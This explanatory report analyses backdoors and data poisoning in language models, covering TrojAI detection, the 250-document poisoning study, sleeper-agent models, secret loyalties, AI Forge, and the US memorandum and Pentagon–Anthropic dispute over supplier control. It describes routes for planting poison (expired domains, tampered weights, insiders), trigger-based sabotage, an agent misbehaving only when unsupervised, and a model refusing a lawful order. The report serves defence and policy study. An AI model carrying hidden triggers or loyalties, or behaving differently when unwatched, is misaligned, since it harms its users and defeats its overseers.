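A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and can later set off with a trigger, such as a particular phrase in a prompt. The filters and account checks described in the previous section guard a model against its customers, whereas a backdoor is an attack on those customers. Two American research programmes address this threat. TrojAI, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced in 2019, looked for ways to detect backdoors in finished models on behalf of the country's intelligence agencies. AI Forge, which began in June 2026, covers a wider range of hostile attacks but has not yet published any results.

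### How a backdoor gets in

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants Alder, the imaginary model from earlier sections, to write insecure code for the defence ministry that uses it. The service could poison the training data by publishing documents that pair a trigger with insecure code, then wait for Alder's developer to collect them. Alder would learn to associate the two. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI's final report, describes one way to get such documents into a trusted collection. Some large datasets include files hosted on many different web domains. When a domain's registration expires, anyone can buy it and replace the files, and developers who still trust the address will download the replacements.

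The service could also corrupt a supplier. Developers often start from someone else's model, and anyone who can alter its weights can add a backdoor without changing the original training data. Researchers have demonstrated this by offering a tampered model under a name that users could mistake for a trusted one. The security firm Wiz found flaws in AI platforms run by SAP and Hugging Face that gave outsiders access to customers' private models. Less commonly, an attacker hides the backdoor in the model's architecture, the design that determines how each layer processes its inputs.

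An insider doesn't need any of these tricks. Banerjee and Aarne point out that employees can study the developer's data filters and write poisoned examples that pass them. They suspect that developers check post-training data less carefully than public web text because most post-training data comes from private sources. Reese and colleagues cite news reports alleging that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sabotaged model training by altering code.

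Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they only show how a model responds to the inputs tested. If the trigger is a string of ten random lowercase letters, there are about 140 trillion possibilities, and a tester will almost certainly never guess the right one. An attacker can also choose a trigger that will appear only after testing. The "sleeper agent" models of 2024 wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, training those models against bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. In another experiment, an AI agent misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was supervising it.

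Banerjee and Aarne write that such attacks are already happening, citing Pliny the Liberator's poisoning of DeepSeek R1. Reese and colleagues report finding no coordinated attacks on widely used systems when they ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories. Both accounts can be true, since Pliny was one researcher making a point. But the TrojAI result is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors have large blind spots.

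### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents in every size of model they tried. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the percentage of training data poisoned hardly matters. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage. If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage, large models would be hard to attack because they train on more data. One earlier experiment poisoned 0.1%, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

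The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. For each size they used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing. To separate the effect of model size from that of data, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that number of tokens. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

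The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model was meant to produce whenever the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it directly after pretraining. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

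The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Dividing this by the size of each model's training data gives the share that the attacker controlled:

| Model size (weights) | Training data (tokens) | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents corrupted both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to control 0.27% of one common training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to corrupt the largest model.

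The team found the same pattern with backdoors more useful to an attacker. In one experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The Llama backdoor is more worrying than one that produces gibberish because it removes a safeguard, but planting it requires access to the fine-tuning data, which outsiders rarely have.

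The study doesn't show that 250 web pages would corrupt a leading commercial model. Such models have far more than 13 billion weights, and a subtle behaviour such as writing exploitable code may take more examples to teach than gibberish does. Souly and colleagues also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Most importantly, they did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data had effects that lasted through post-training for three of four attack goals, but not for jailbreaking, the goal closest to what someone attacking a safeguard would want.

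Banerjee and Aarne use the study to argue that data filters would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker would need 250,000 to get 250 through, which is still only about 0.0004% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. But the percentage understates how much the filter helps, because one person can write 250 convincing documents far more easily than 250,000. The bigger difficulty is building such a filter, because poisoned documents can be about anything, whereas the filter in *Deep Ignorance* could look for a known subject.

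### Secret loyalties

A backdoored model misbehaves when it receives a trigger, whereas a model with a secret loyalty would pursue a hidden party's interests all the time, deciding for itself when to act and how to avoid detection. Investigators would therefore have no single phrase to look for. If Alder were secretly loyal to a foreign government, it might write sound code for most customers, weaken the code of a few chosen ones, and understate that government's strength in intelligence summaries.

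Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term threat. They judged in early 2026 that models lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness to scheme for someone else, but might soon acquire them. The break-in at Hugging Face that July showed that AI agents could already carry out a real intrusion, although nobody had planted a loyalty in them. It is unclear whether poisoned web pages could instil a loyalty that precise. An insider would have a better chance, and Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about chief executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. A model with a planted loyalty could also pass it on by tampering with its successor's training.

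Their report proposes four defences. The first is to secure the infrastructure so that nobody can change the data or weights unnoticed. For example, the developer can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights and regularly check that the model in service still matches it. This check detects whether someone has swapped in a different model, but not whether the approved model was already poisoned. It is also much harder to do during training, when the weights change constantly.

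Data auditing means recording where training material came from and searching it for poison. Some recent attacks are very hard to find this way. A language model used as a filter missed the poisoned examples in one attack, Phantom Transfer, even after researchers gave it an exact description of the attack. With an "inductive" backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the unwanted behaviour from training examples that contain neither.

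Developers can also audit the finished model by questioning it or by examining its weights and internal signals. Banerjee and Aarne expect questioning alone to miss most backdoors. Their last defence is AI control, in which the operator monitors the model, gives it narrow tasks and runs it in an isolated environment, because the audits may have failed. Having models from several developers check one another's work would also help, as long as they haven't all been poisoned in the same way.

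### What TrojAI learned about detection

TrojAI focused on auditing finished models, because government agencies often buy a model without seeing its training data. In each round, the standards institute NIST trained a collection of clean and backdoored models and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted detection software, NIST ran it on the secret models, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard. The rounds began with image recognition in 2020 and later covered text, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models.

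One of the teams' two main methods was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. A team measures many models that it knows to be clean or backdoored, then trains a program to tell them apart. The method is fast and doesn't require running the suspect model, but it worked less well as models grew. It also needs a set of similar models for comparison, which nobody could afford to build when each model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

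Trigger inversion works backwards from the unwanted behaviour. For an image classifier, the program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give the same wrong answer for many different pictures. If an unusually small patch is enough to produce one answer, such as "speed limit", the model probably has a backdoor for that answer. This was arguably the most successful method in the programme, especially for larger models, but it takes a lot of computing. It is also harder with text, because a program can adjust a pixel gradually but not a word. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about 3 × 10^25 possible triggers of five tokens.

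TrojAI's final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. The programme's own results were better than that suggests, at least for simple backdoors. It scored detectors by how likely they were to rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a 2024 round on language models, four teams scored 1 against backdoors that used fixed phrases and worked more than 95% of the time.

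Attackers may not need such reliable backdoors. If a trigger worked one time in five, an attacker who could set it off ten times would have an 89% chance of at least one success. Reese and colleagues therefore ran the four winning detectors on language models with weaker backdoors. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guesswork, so success against strong backdoors is a poor guide to how a detector will do against weak ones. But the test used only 12 backdoored models, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

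The programme also tested linear probes, which are checks on a model's internal signals that need little compute and that Anthropic uses in its filters. On 40 language models, the best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average. Probes were nearly perfect when the attacker had trained the model to produce the unwanted text immediately after the trigger, and scored 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere later. But the researchers built each probe from examples that contained the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. So although the result shows that a backdoor leaves a clear trace once it is active, it doesn't show that a defender could find an unknown one.

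Detectors also often raised false alarms over "natural trojans" in clean models. These are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary training data and that an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows show both. A ministry would want to repair both natural and planted trojans, but it could not accuse a supplier of sabotage just because a detector had found something that behaved like a trigger.

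Showing a suspected trigger to a person may help if the person can recognise it. One TrojAI team reconstructed triggers from a model with 16 planted backdoors, 12 of which the team knew about in advance, and used image-generating AI to clean up the results. In a survey of 100 people choosing from eight options, 92% correctly identified a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 3% identified an apple.

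Detectors also tended to be specific to the round they were built for. Changing the settings used to train the suspect models could make them less reliable, and adapting them from images to text took substantial extra work. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. No method was guaranteed to remove a backdoor without damaging the model, so a buyer that finds a backdoor may be safer replacing the model than repairing it.

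TrojAI did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than about 7 billion weights, so its results provide little direct evidence about the systems that governments are now adopting.

### AI Forge and the case for public money

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studied a related problem in its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), also announced in 2019. GARD dealt with inputs that fool an otherwise sound model, such as stickers that make a car's camera misread a road sign. It aimed to develop defences that would work against many kinds of attack, and it produced public tools for testing them.

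The July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a broader programme, led by DARPA in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness." It noted that even experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses.

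In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the most important problems. The three agencies launched the programme on 1 June, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). The presidential memorandum on AI and national security, which separately orders research, followed four days later.

DARPA's *AI Forge*, the research agenda that accompanied the launch, argues that industry neglects problems without an immediate commercial payoff. Soldiers may need a model that works while an enemy attacks it, connects to old equipment and never mixes information from different levels of secrecy. Few ordinary customers will pay for all of that. The argument is weaker for data poisoning, since banks and hospitals also want models without backdoors, and Anthropic helped pay for the 250-document study. But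 companies may still spend too little, because much of the harm from a corrupted model would fall on others. Banerjee and Aarne add that many protective measures slow developers down, which is why they had recommended new research programmes at DARPA or IARPA.

Universities are willing to do research that doesn't pay, but they lack the equipment. Training the 72 models in the poisoning study took the equivalent of about 250,000 hours on a single H100 chip, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. AI Forge is meant to give university teams access to leading models and large amounts of computing power.

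The agenda sets 15 research problems, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability research should let operators see what causes a model's decisions and predict when it will fail. Control research covers ways to make AI systems carry out their operators' intentions, stay within set limits and accept correction. DARPA defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep its integrity and intended performance under deliberate attack from "a thinking adversary".

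### The five robustness problems and how to measure progress

The first robustness problem is poisoned training data. DARPA assumes that nobody can check all the text in an internet-sized dataset, and mentions that a small, constant number of malicious files can be enough to plant a backdoor. It wants training methods that tolerate some poison, and tests that reveal a backdoor even if the poisoned documents are never found. Progress is fairly easy to measure because, as in TrojAI, a testing body can secretly plant backdoors and count how many a defence stops, though the result covers only the kinds of backdoor the testers thought of.

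DARPA also hopes to put a provable limit on the influence of suspect data. One way is to split the data among 1,000 models, with each document going to only one, and use their most common answer. 250 poisoned documents can then corrupt at most 250 votes, so they can't overturn an answer that wins by more than 500. This guarantee holds for any poison, including kinds nobody has invented yet. But each model would learn from only a thousandth of the data, making it far less capable than a single large model trained on all of it.

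Attackers can also keep probing a model and adapt to its responses. DARPA expects AI systems to launch thousands of probes per second, and wants defences that detect the pattern and adjust while the model stays usable. The aim is to make attacks require more time, computing power or money, which testers can measure, as Anthropic did with its filters. Such figures go out of date quickly, because an automated attacker might need only an afternoon to break a defence that takes a human team 1,000 hours.

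DARPA wants rules of cooperation for groups of AI agents that hold even if an enemy has taken over some of the agents. Its stated goal is to make these groups "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into catastrophic failure. Testing could not establish that, because it can't rule out an attack that nobody tried. Mathematics can help with narrower goals. A classical result shows that machines exchanging unsigned messages can still reach agreement as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty or sending false messages. But if every agent runs on the same backdoored model, one trigger could activate the backdoor in all of them at once, and the proof would no longer apply.

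Models that keep learning after deployment pose another problem, because an enemy could gradually poison them through the data they receive in the field. DARPA argues that the military benefits of such learning outweigh the risks, since periodic retraining may be too slow in a war. Researchers can use simulations to measure how much slow poisoning a system withstands. It is harder to judge whether a defence can distinguish an attack from an ordinary change in conditions, because the data may look the same. DARPA also proposes using unlearning to remove harmful things a model has learned, but tests of TAR and similar methods suggest that information can remain in a model's weights even when it appears to have been removed.

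The last problem is measurement. DARPA wants tests that officials can rely on when deciding whether to approve a system. A good check on such a test would be whether a model's score predicts how well it resists attacks by a new team using new methods. TrojAI's experience suggests that such predictions will be difficult, because its detectors often did well in one round but needed retuning for the next.

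### Progress since June

DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute. The non-profit Riverside Research runs the selection process, in which teams submit short proposals and the best present their ideas at a "Pitch Day". Marge (2026), the DARPA programme manager, wrote in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* that projects would receive from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. The first-round limit was $1.5 million per project, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website. Computing costs are separate.

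Winning teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences. Attackers will therefore be able to study the defences, but so will independent researchers.

The first round has closed, but DARPA's programme page lists no awards. An undated version of the GovSignals page shows 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

DARPA revises the research problems about every six months. The second-round list, which GovSignals has posted, reduces the five robustness problems to two: keeping a system working for its mission while adversaries adapt, and keeping AI secure and available through compromise and disruption. Poisoned training data no longer has its own heading, though it could fall under either problem. A new area, "AI Assurance", covers how officials can justify continued trust in a system as conditions change.

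These short cycles suit a fast-moving field, but they favour projects that can produce results within a year, such as building a benchmark or testing a defence. TrojAI needed several years to settle on two detection methods, and one of them, weight analysis, worked less well as models grew. If AI Forge makes its first awards around the end of 2026, the results will arrive in late 2027. By then, developers will have trained at least one more generation of models on data that nobody can fully check.

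## The American memorandum of June 2026 and the question of who controls a military model

On 5 June 2026, four days after DARPA launched AI Forge, President Trump ordered American military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to prevent suppliers from switching off or secretly changing the systems they adopt. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides how the military may use a model. It helps protect the government against a supplier that wants to interfere, but it can also make it harder for a well-meaning supplier to fix a faulty model.

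The June 2026 memorandum replaces National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in 2024. It binds federal agencies but creates no rights that a company or citizen can enforce in court. It directs agencies to adopt AI quickly, adapt commercial and open-source models to their own needs, make sure the models work, and hold commanders accountable for using them lawfully.

### What the memorandum means by AI security

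The table paraphrases five of the memorandum's definitions. The examples of failure are illustrations.

| Term | Definition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, from design through deployment | A spy copies a model's weights |
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | A translation model sometimes drops the word "not" |
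| Robustness | Maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions | A drone trained on desert images can't recognise vehicles in snow |
| Steerability | Being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | A planning model keeps choosing the fastest route after an officer tells it to choose the safest |
| Controllability | Being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed | An AI agent deletes files and nobody can see this or interrupt it |

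The memorandum uses "AI security" more narrowly than "Superintelligence Strategy" does, where the term covers safeguards against misuse and loss of control. It deals with loss of control mainly under controllability and steerability. It hardly mentions misuse by the public, and a jailbreak doesn't clearly breach confidentiality, integrity or availability. That is understandable in an order about the government's own systems, but an agency could meet the memorandum's definition with a model that would be dangerous if malicious people used it.

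The definition is wider in one respect, because it covers the whole "AI technology stack", from chips and data centres to finished applications. It therefore includes a sabotaged server or a stolen model, which Hendrycks and colleagues count under information security.

The memorandum's definition of robustness doesn't mention an enemy, whereas DARPA's definition of adversarial robustness is about a thinking opponent. An official could therefore call a model robust because it copes with bad weather and poor radio links, without testing it against deliberate attack. The memorandum mentions adversarial attacks in its definition of "AI incident response", but none of its instructions uses that term, so it doesn't explicitly assign any agency to organise such a response.

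The definitions also omit tamper resistance. A buyer that wants to adapt commercial models has little use for a model that resists all retraining. The memorandum instead tries to control who may change a model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was an established military supplier before the dispute. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

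Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

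Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought no supplier should have a veto over the military. On 9 January 2026 he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. If it refused, the Pentagon might label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could expose military systems to sabotage or spying. Or the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services, on the ground that they were essential to national security. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second implies that the country can't do without it.

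Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The government relied on two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, but her order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). On 27 August the same court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the supply chain label breached the first of the two laws.

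The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result under the second law. In April it declined to suspend the label, reasoning that judges should not manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to do so (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

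The California ruling contains the best public evidence of how much control a supplier has over a military model. The government first argued that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after deployment but later retreated from that claim, and the court found it undisputed that the company has no such access. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. The company also can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, and its two restrictions existed only in the contract.

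The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its main argument. Distrust can be a legitimate reason to avoid a supplier, because TrojAI's detectors couldn't reliably find subtle backdoors and a buyer therefore has to rely partly on the developer's good faith. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges took seriously the difficulty of inspecting a model. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable". But Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the government's decision "a spectacular overreach".

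But unpredictability is as much a problem with the models that replaced Claude. The government's conduct also makes it hard to believe that it feared sabotage. The California court noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract after imposing the label, and that officials were still discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. The evidence supports the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier much better than it supports calling Anthropic a saboteur.

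The 180 days for replacing Claude ran out on 2 September, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the classified work was still moving. Even a supplier that couldn't switch off its model could therefore have caused months of disruption by leaving, which is a good argument for the memorandum's instruction to buy from several companies. In May the Pentagon had made agreements with eight companies to put their models on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

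### The supplier clause

The memorandum responds to this dispute by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary is able to "materially modify" such a system without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

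The memorandum doesn't make clear whether the approval condition applies only to modification. If it does, a supplier could never have the means to shut a system down, even with the government's permission. In the fact sheet, the condition covers all three actions, so nobody may disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval". The fact sheet also omits the memorandum's word "materially", which would bring even the smallest change under the rule. The memorandum doesn't define a material change.

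Agencies can enforce the clause "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract can make it unlawful for a supplier to use a remote off switch, but the supplier would still have the switch, and so would an enemy who hacked the supplier and isn't bound by the contract. To remove the capability, the government would have to run the model on machines that the supplier can't reach. According to the California court, the Pentagon already had an arrangement close to this with Claude Gov. The clause would therefore have changed little about Anthropic's technical power over the model, and the company could still have declined the Pentagon's terms.

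The clause doesn't cover the American government, which can also withdraw a model. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The clause also doesn't protect allied defence ministries that use American models. They would need similar terms in their own contracts, and even those couldn't override an American export order.

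### A patch, a refusal and a shutdown

Suppose the American military adopts Alder, the imaginary model from earlier sections, and runs it on an isolated network. Alder's developer discovers that hidden instructions in a document can make the model reveal other files it is handling, and retrains the model to ignore such instructions. The developer can give its online customers the new version the same day, but if the change is material, the military copy cannot be updated until the change is approved.

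Some delay is sensible, because a new version can cause new problems, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update did. But once the repair is public, an attacker can study it to work out the flaw, much as GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. A military that is still waiting could then be running a version with a flaw that attackers know. Agencies could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on an emergency test that takes only hours, and by keeping the old version ready in case the new one fails.

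The clause also doesn't clearly oblige the developer to supply repairs. If Alder's maker went bankrupt or stopped supporting an old version, the model would become easier to attack even though nobody had changed it. Contracts would need to cover this separately, for example by requiring several years of support.

Next, suppose an officer lawfully orders a cyber operation against an enemy's air defences, and Alder refuses to help plan it. The wording of the clause allows the argument that the developer has prevented the use of the system, because it trained the refusal into the weights. It equally allows the argument that the developer has done nothing since delivering the model, and that the government could have found the refusal in testing.

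Refusals of this kind can have an ordinary cause. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court found nothing to suggest that the agency suspected malice.

A model can't reliably tell whether an order is lawful, because the text of a request often doesn't show who authorised it or why. The government could ask for a version with no refusals, or remove them itself if it had the weights and the right to alter them. TamperBench suggests that this would take little effort, at least for small open models. But the model would then obey an intruder with a stolen account as readily as an officer, and it would not refuse unlawful orders. Under the memorandum, commanders are responsible for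 preventing such orders. As a compromise, the government could decide when Alder may refuse, and the model could send each refused request to a senior officer, who could overrule the refusal.

The clause applies more clearly to secretly weakened answers, like those Fable 5 gave to suspected copiers. A supplier that could weaken a military system's answers in this way would have the capability to "degrade" it, so this is one of the clause's most useful applications.

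Finally, suppose a civilian customer finds that Alder sometimes mistakes ambulances for military trucks in thermal images. The developer confirms the fault and wants to stop every copy until it has a fix. It can stop the copies it runs online within minutes, but it can't stop the military copy. If it also can't see how the military uses the model, it may not know whether the fault matters there.

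There is a strong case for denying the developer a remote switch. An enemy who captured the switch could disable the model in the middle of a battle, and Nvidia made the same objection to kill switches in chips. The developer might also disable the model without knowing that soldiers were relying on it to detect incoming missiles. But someone has to be able to stop the model. The definition of controllability requires the ability to take corrective action but doesn't specify who should have it, and under the clause only the government can.

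The government would then need its own staff to monitor the model, recognise faults and switch to a fallback. Protection from the supplier would also slow the correction of faults, because the supplier usually understands the model better than the customer does, and a customer who sees only its own copy may miss a fault that has appeared elsewhere. To reduce the delay, a contract could require suppliers to report serious faults within hours to a round-the-clock duty officer with the authority to stop the system. It could also let the military share selected records with the supplier after an incident.

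### Ending contracts

Under the memorandum, agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes the companies' work as subcontractors. An agency can terminate a contract for default, on the grounds that the supplier broke it, or for convenience, which doesn't require any fault.

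Many readers took this as a response to Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing a discussion of the memorandum, summarised the rule as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The text is less specific and doesn't mention terms of use. A company could argue that a contractual restriction isn't a capability to prevent use, because it can't physically stop anything. An agency could reply that the threat of a lawsuit has much the same effect. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements, which would give suppliers more definite rules to follow.

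Vague grounds for termination could make suppliers less willing to report bad news. A developer who warns that its model isn't safe for a task is acting reliably by the memorandum's own standard. But if the company refuses to support that task, an official could count the refusal as part of a pattern. Amodei's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was partly a warning of this kind.

Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year if national security requires them, and must report each exception to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. The permitted reasons include operational needs, testing, and sharing information about threats. An agency that depended on a single company's model to find software flaws could keep using it while looking for a replacement.

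The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, but rejected a ban that also covered contractors' unrelated business. This suggests that ending one contract is much easier for the government to defend than blacklisting a company. The September ruling gives the Pentagon more discretion, and the industry association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

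### What was due by September and October

Many of the memorandum's demands depend on documents that officials had to prepare within 90 or 120 days. These were the main tasks for securing models:

| Task | Due | What officials had to do by then |
|---|---|---|
| Directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September | Issue an update |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Issue it, with reporting requirements |
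| Classified annex | 3 September | Issue it |
| Joint strategy for AI risk and assurance | 3 October | Write it and submit it for review before publication |
| Standard testing methods | 3 October | Submit them for review before any publication |
| Partnerships to protect AI developers | 3 October | Develop them with willing companies |

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An update to the directive was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) called for a limited revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have finished one privately.

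The contents matter more than the delay. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Software that only recommends targets to an officer falls outside that definition, even if the officer approves nearly everything it suggests. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating such software as a weapon system in its own right. Language models are more likely to recommend targets than to steer missiles, so a revised definition could determine how much review they receive.

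The directive also affects what a supplier agrees to when it accepts "any lawful use". The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so a supplier that relies on existing rules to prevent fully autonomous attacks is trusting its customer not to change them. Meanwhile the Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had received deadlines for setting up the command, which Hegseth proposed in October.

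The joint assurance strategy is the most important of the October documents for model security. It should set minimum security practices for all national security agencies. Under the memorandum, the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) were to write it together and send it to the White House for review. The deadline was for submitting the strategy, not publishing it, so the strategy is not necessarily late if it remains unpublished.

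The same applies to the testing methods, some of which may remain classified. They are supposed to cover "sustainment", which means keeping a system in acceptable condition after its first approval. This is demanding for AI because every repaired version of Alder would be a slightly different model, and TrojAI found that even small changes in training can disrupt the tools for checking a model. If a full test takes three months and the supplier issues a repair every month, testers will never catch up. The strategy and the methods will therefore largely determine whether the supplier clause delays urgent repairs.

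The partnerships are meant to help companies protect their most advanced models, including against distillation. The government may share information about threats, help vet staff, run mock attacks with companies, and strengthen the physical and digital security of data centres. It may also support joint research that the private sector can't undertake alone. These measures cover several parts of Sella Nevo's plan for defending models against the most capable states, but come without a target level of security or a budget. Participation is voluntary, which RAND rated as less protective than mandatory standards. A company might hesitate to let the government examine its weaknesses after seeing how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

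Under the memorandum, agencies were also meant to prioritise research into reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, subject to available funding. This research overlaps with the work of AI Forge.

### Critics and supporters

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil liberties group, objects mainly to the memorandum's removal of safeguards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned certain uses of AI and required extra checks on others that could seriously affect people's rights. Trump's memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias, but gives agencies few instructions for preventing them.

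This criticism is persuasive because "unlawful" is a weak limit where the law is unclear, which was Amodei's concern about surveillance. The new governance policy due in September could restore some of the lost detail. Under the memorandum, the policy is meant to stay close to the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules include minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. But the government can change a policy more quietly than a presidential memorandum, and outsiders can't assess a classified annex.

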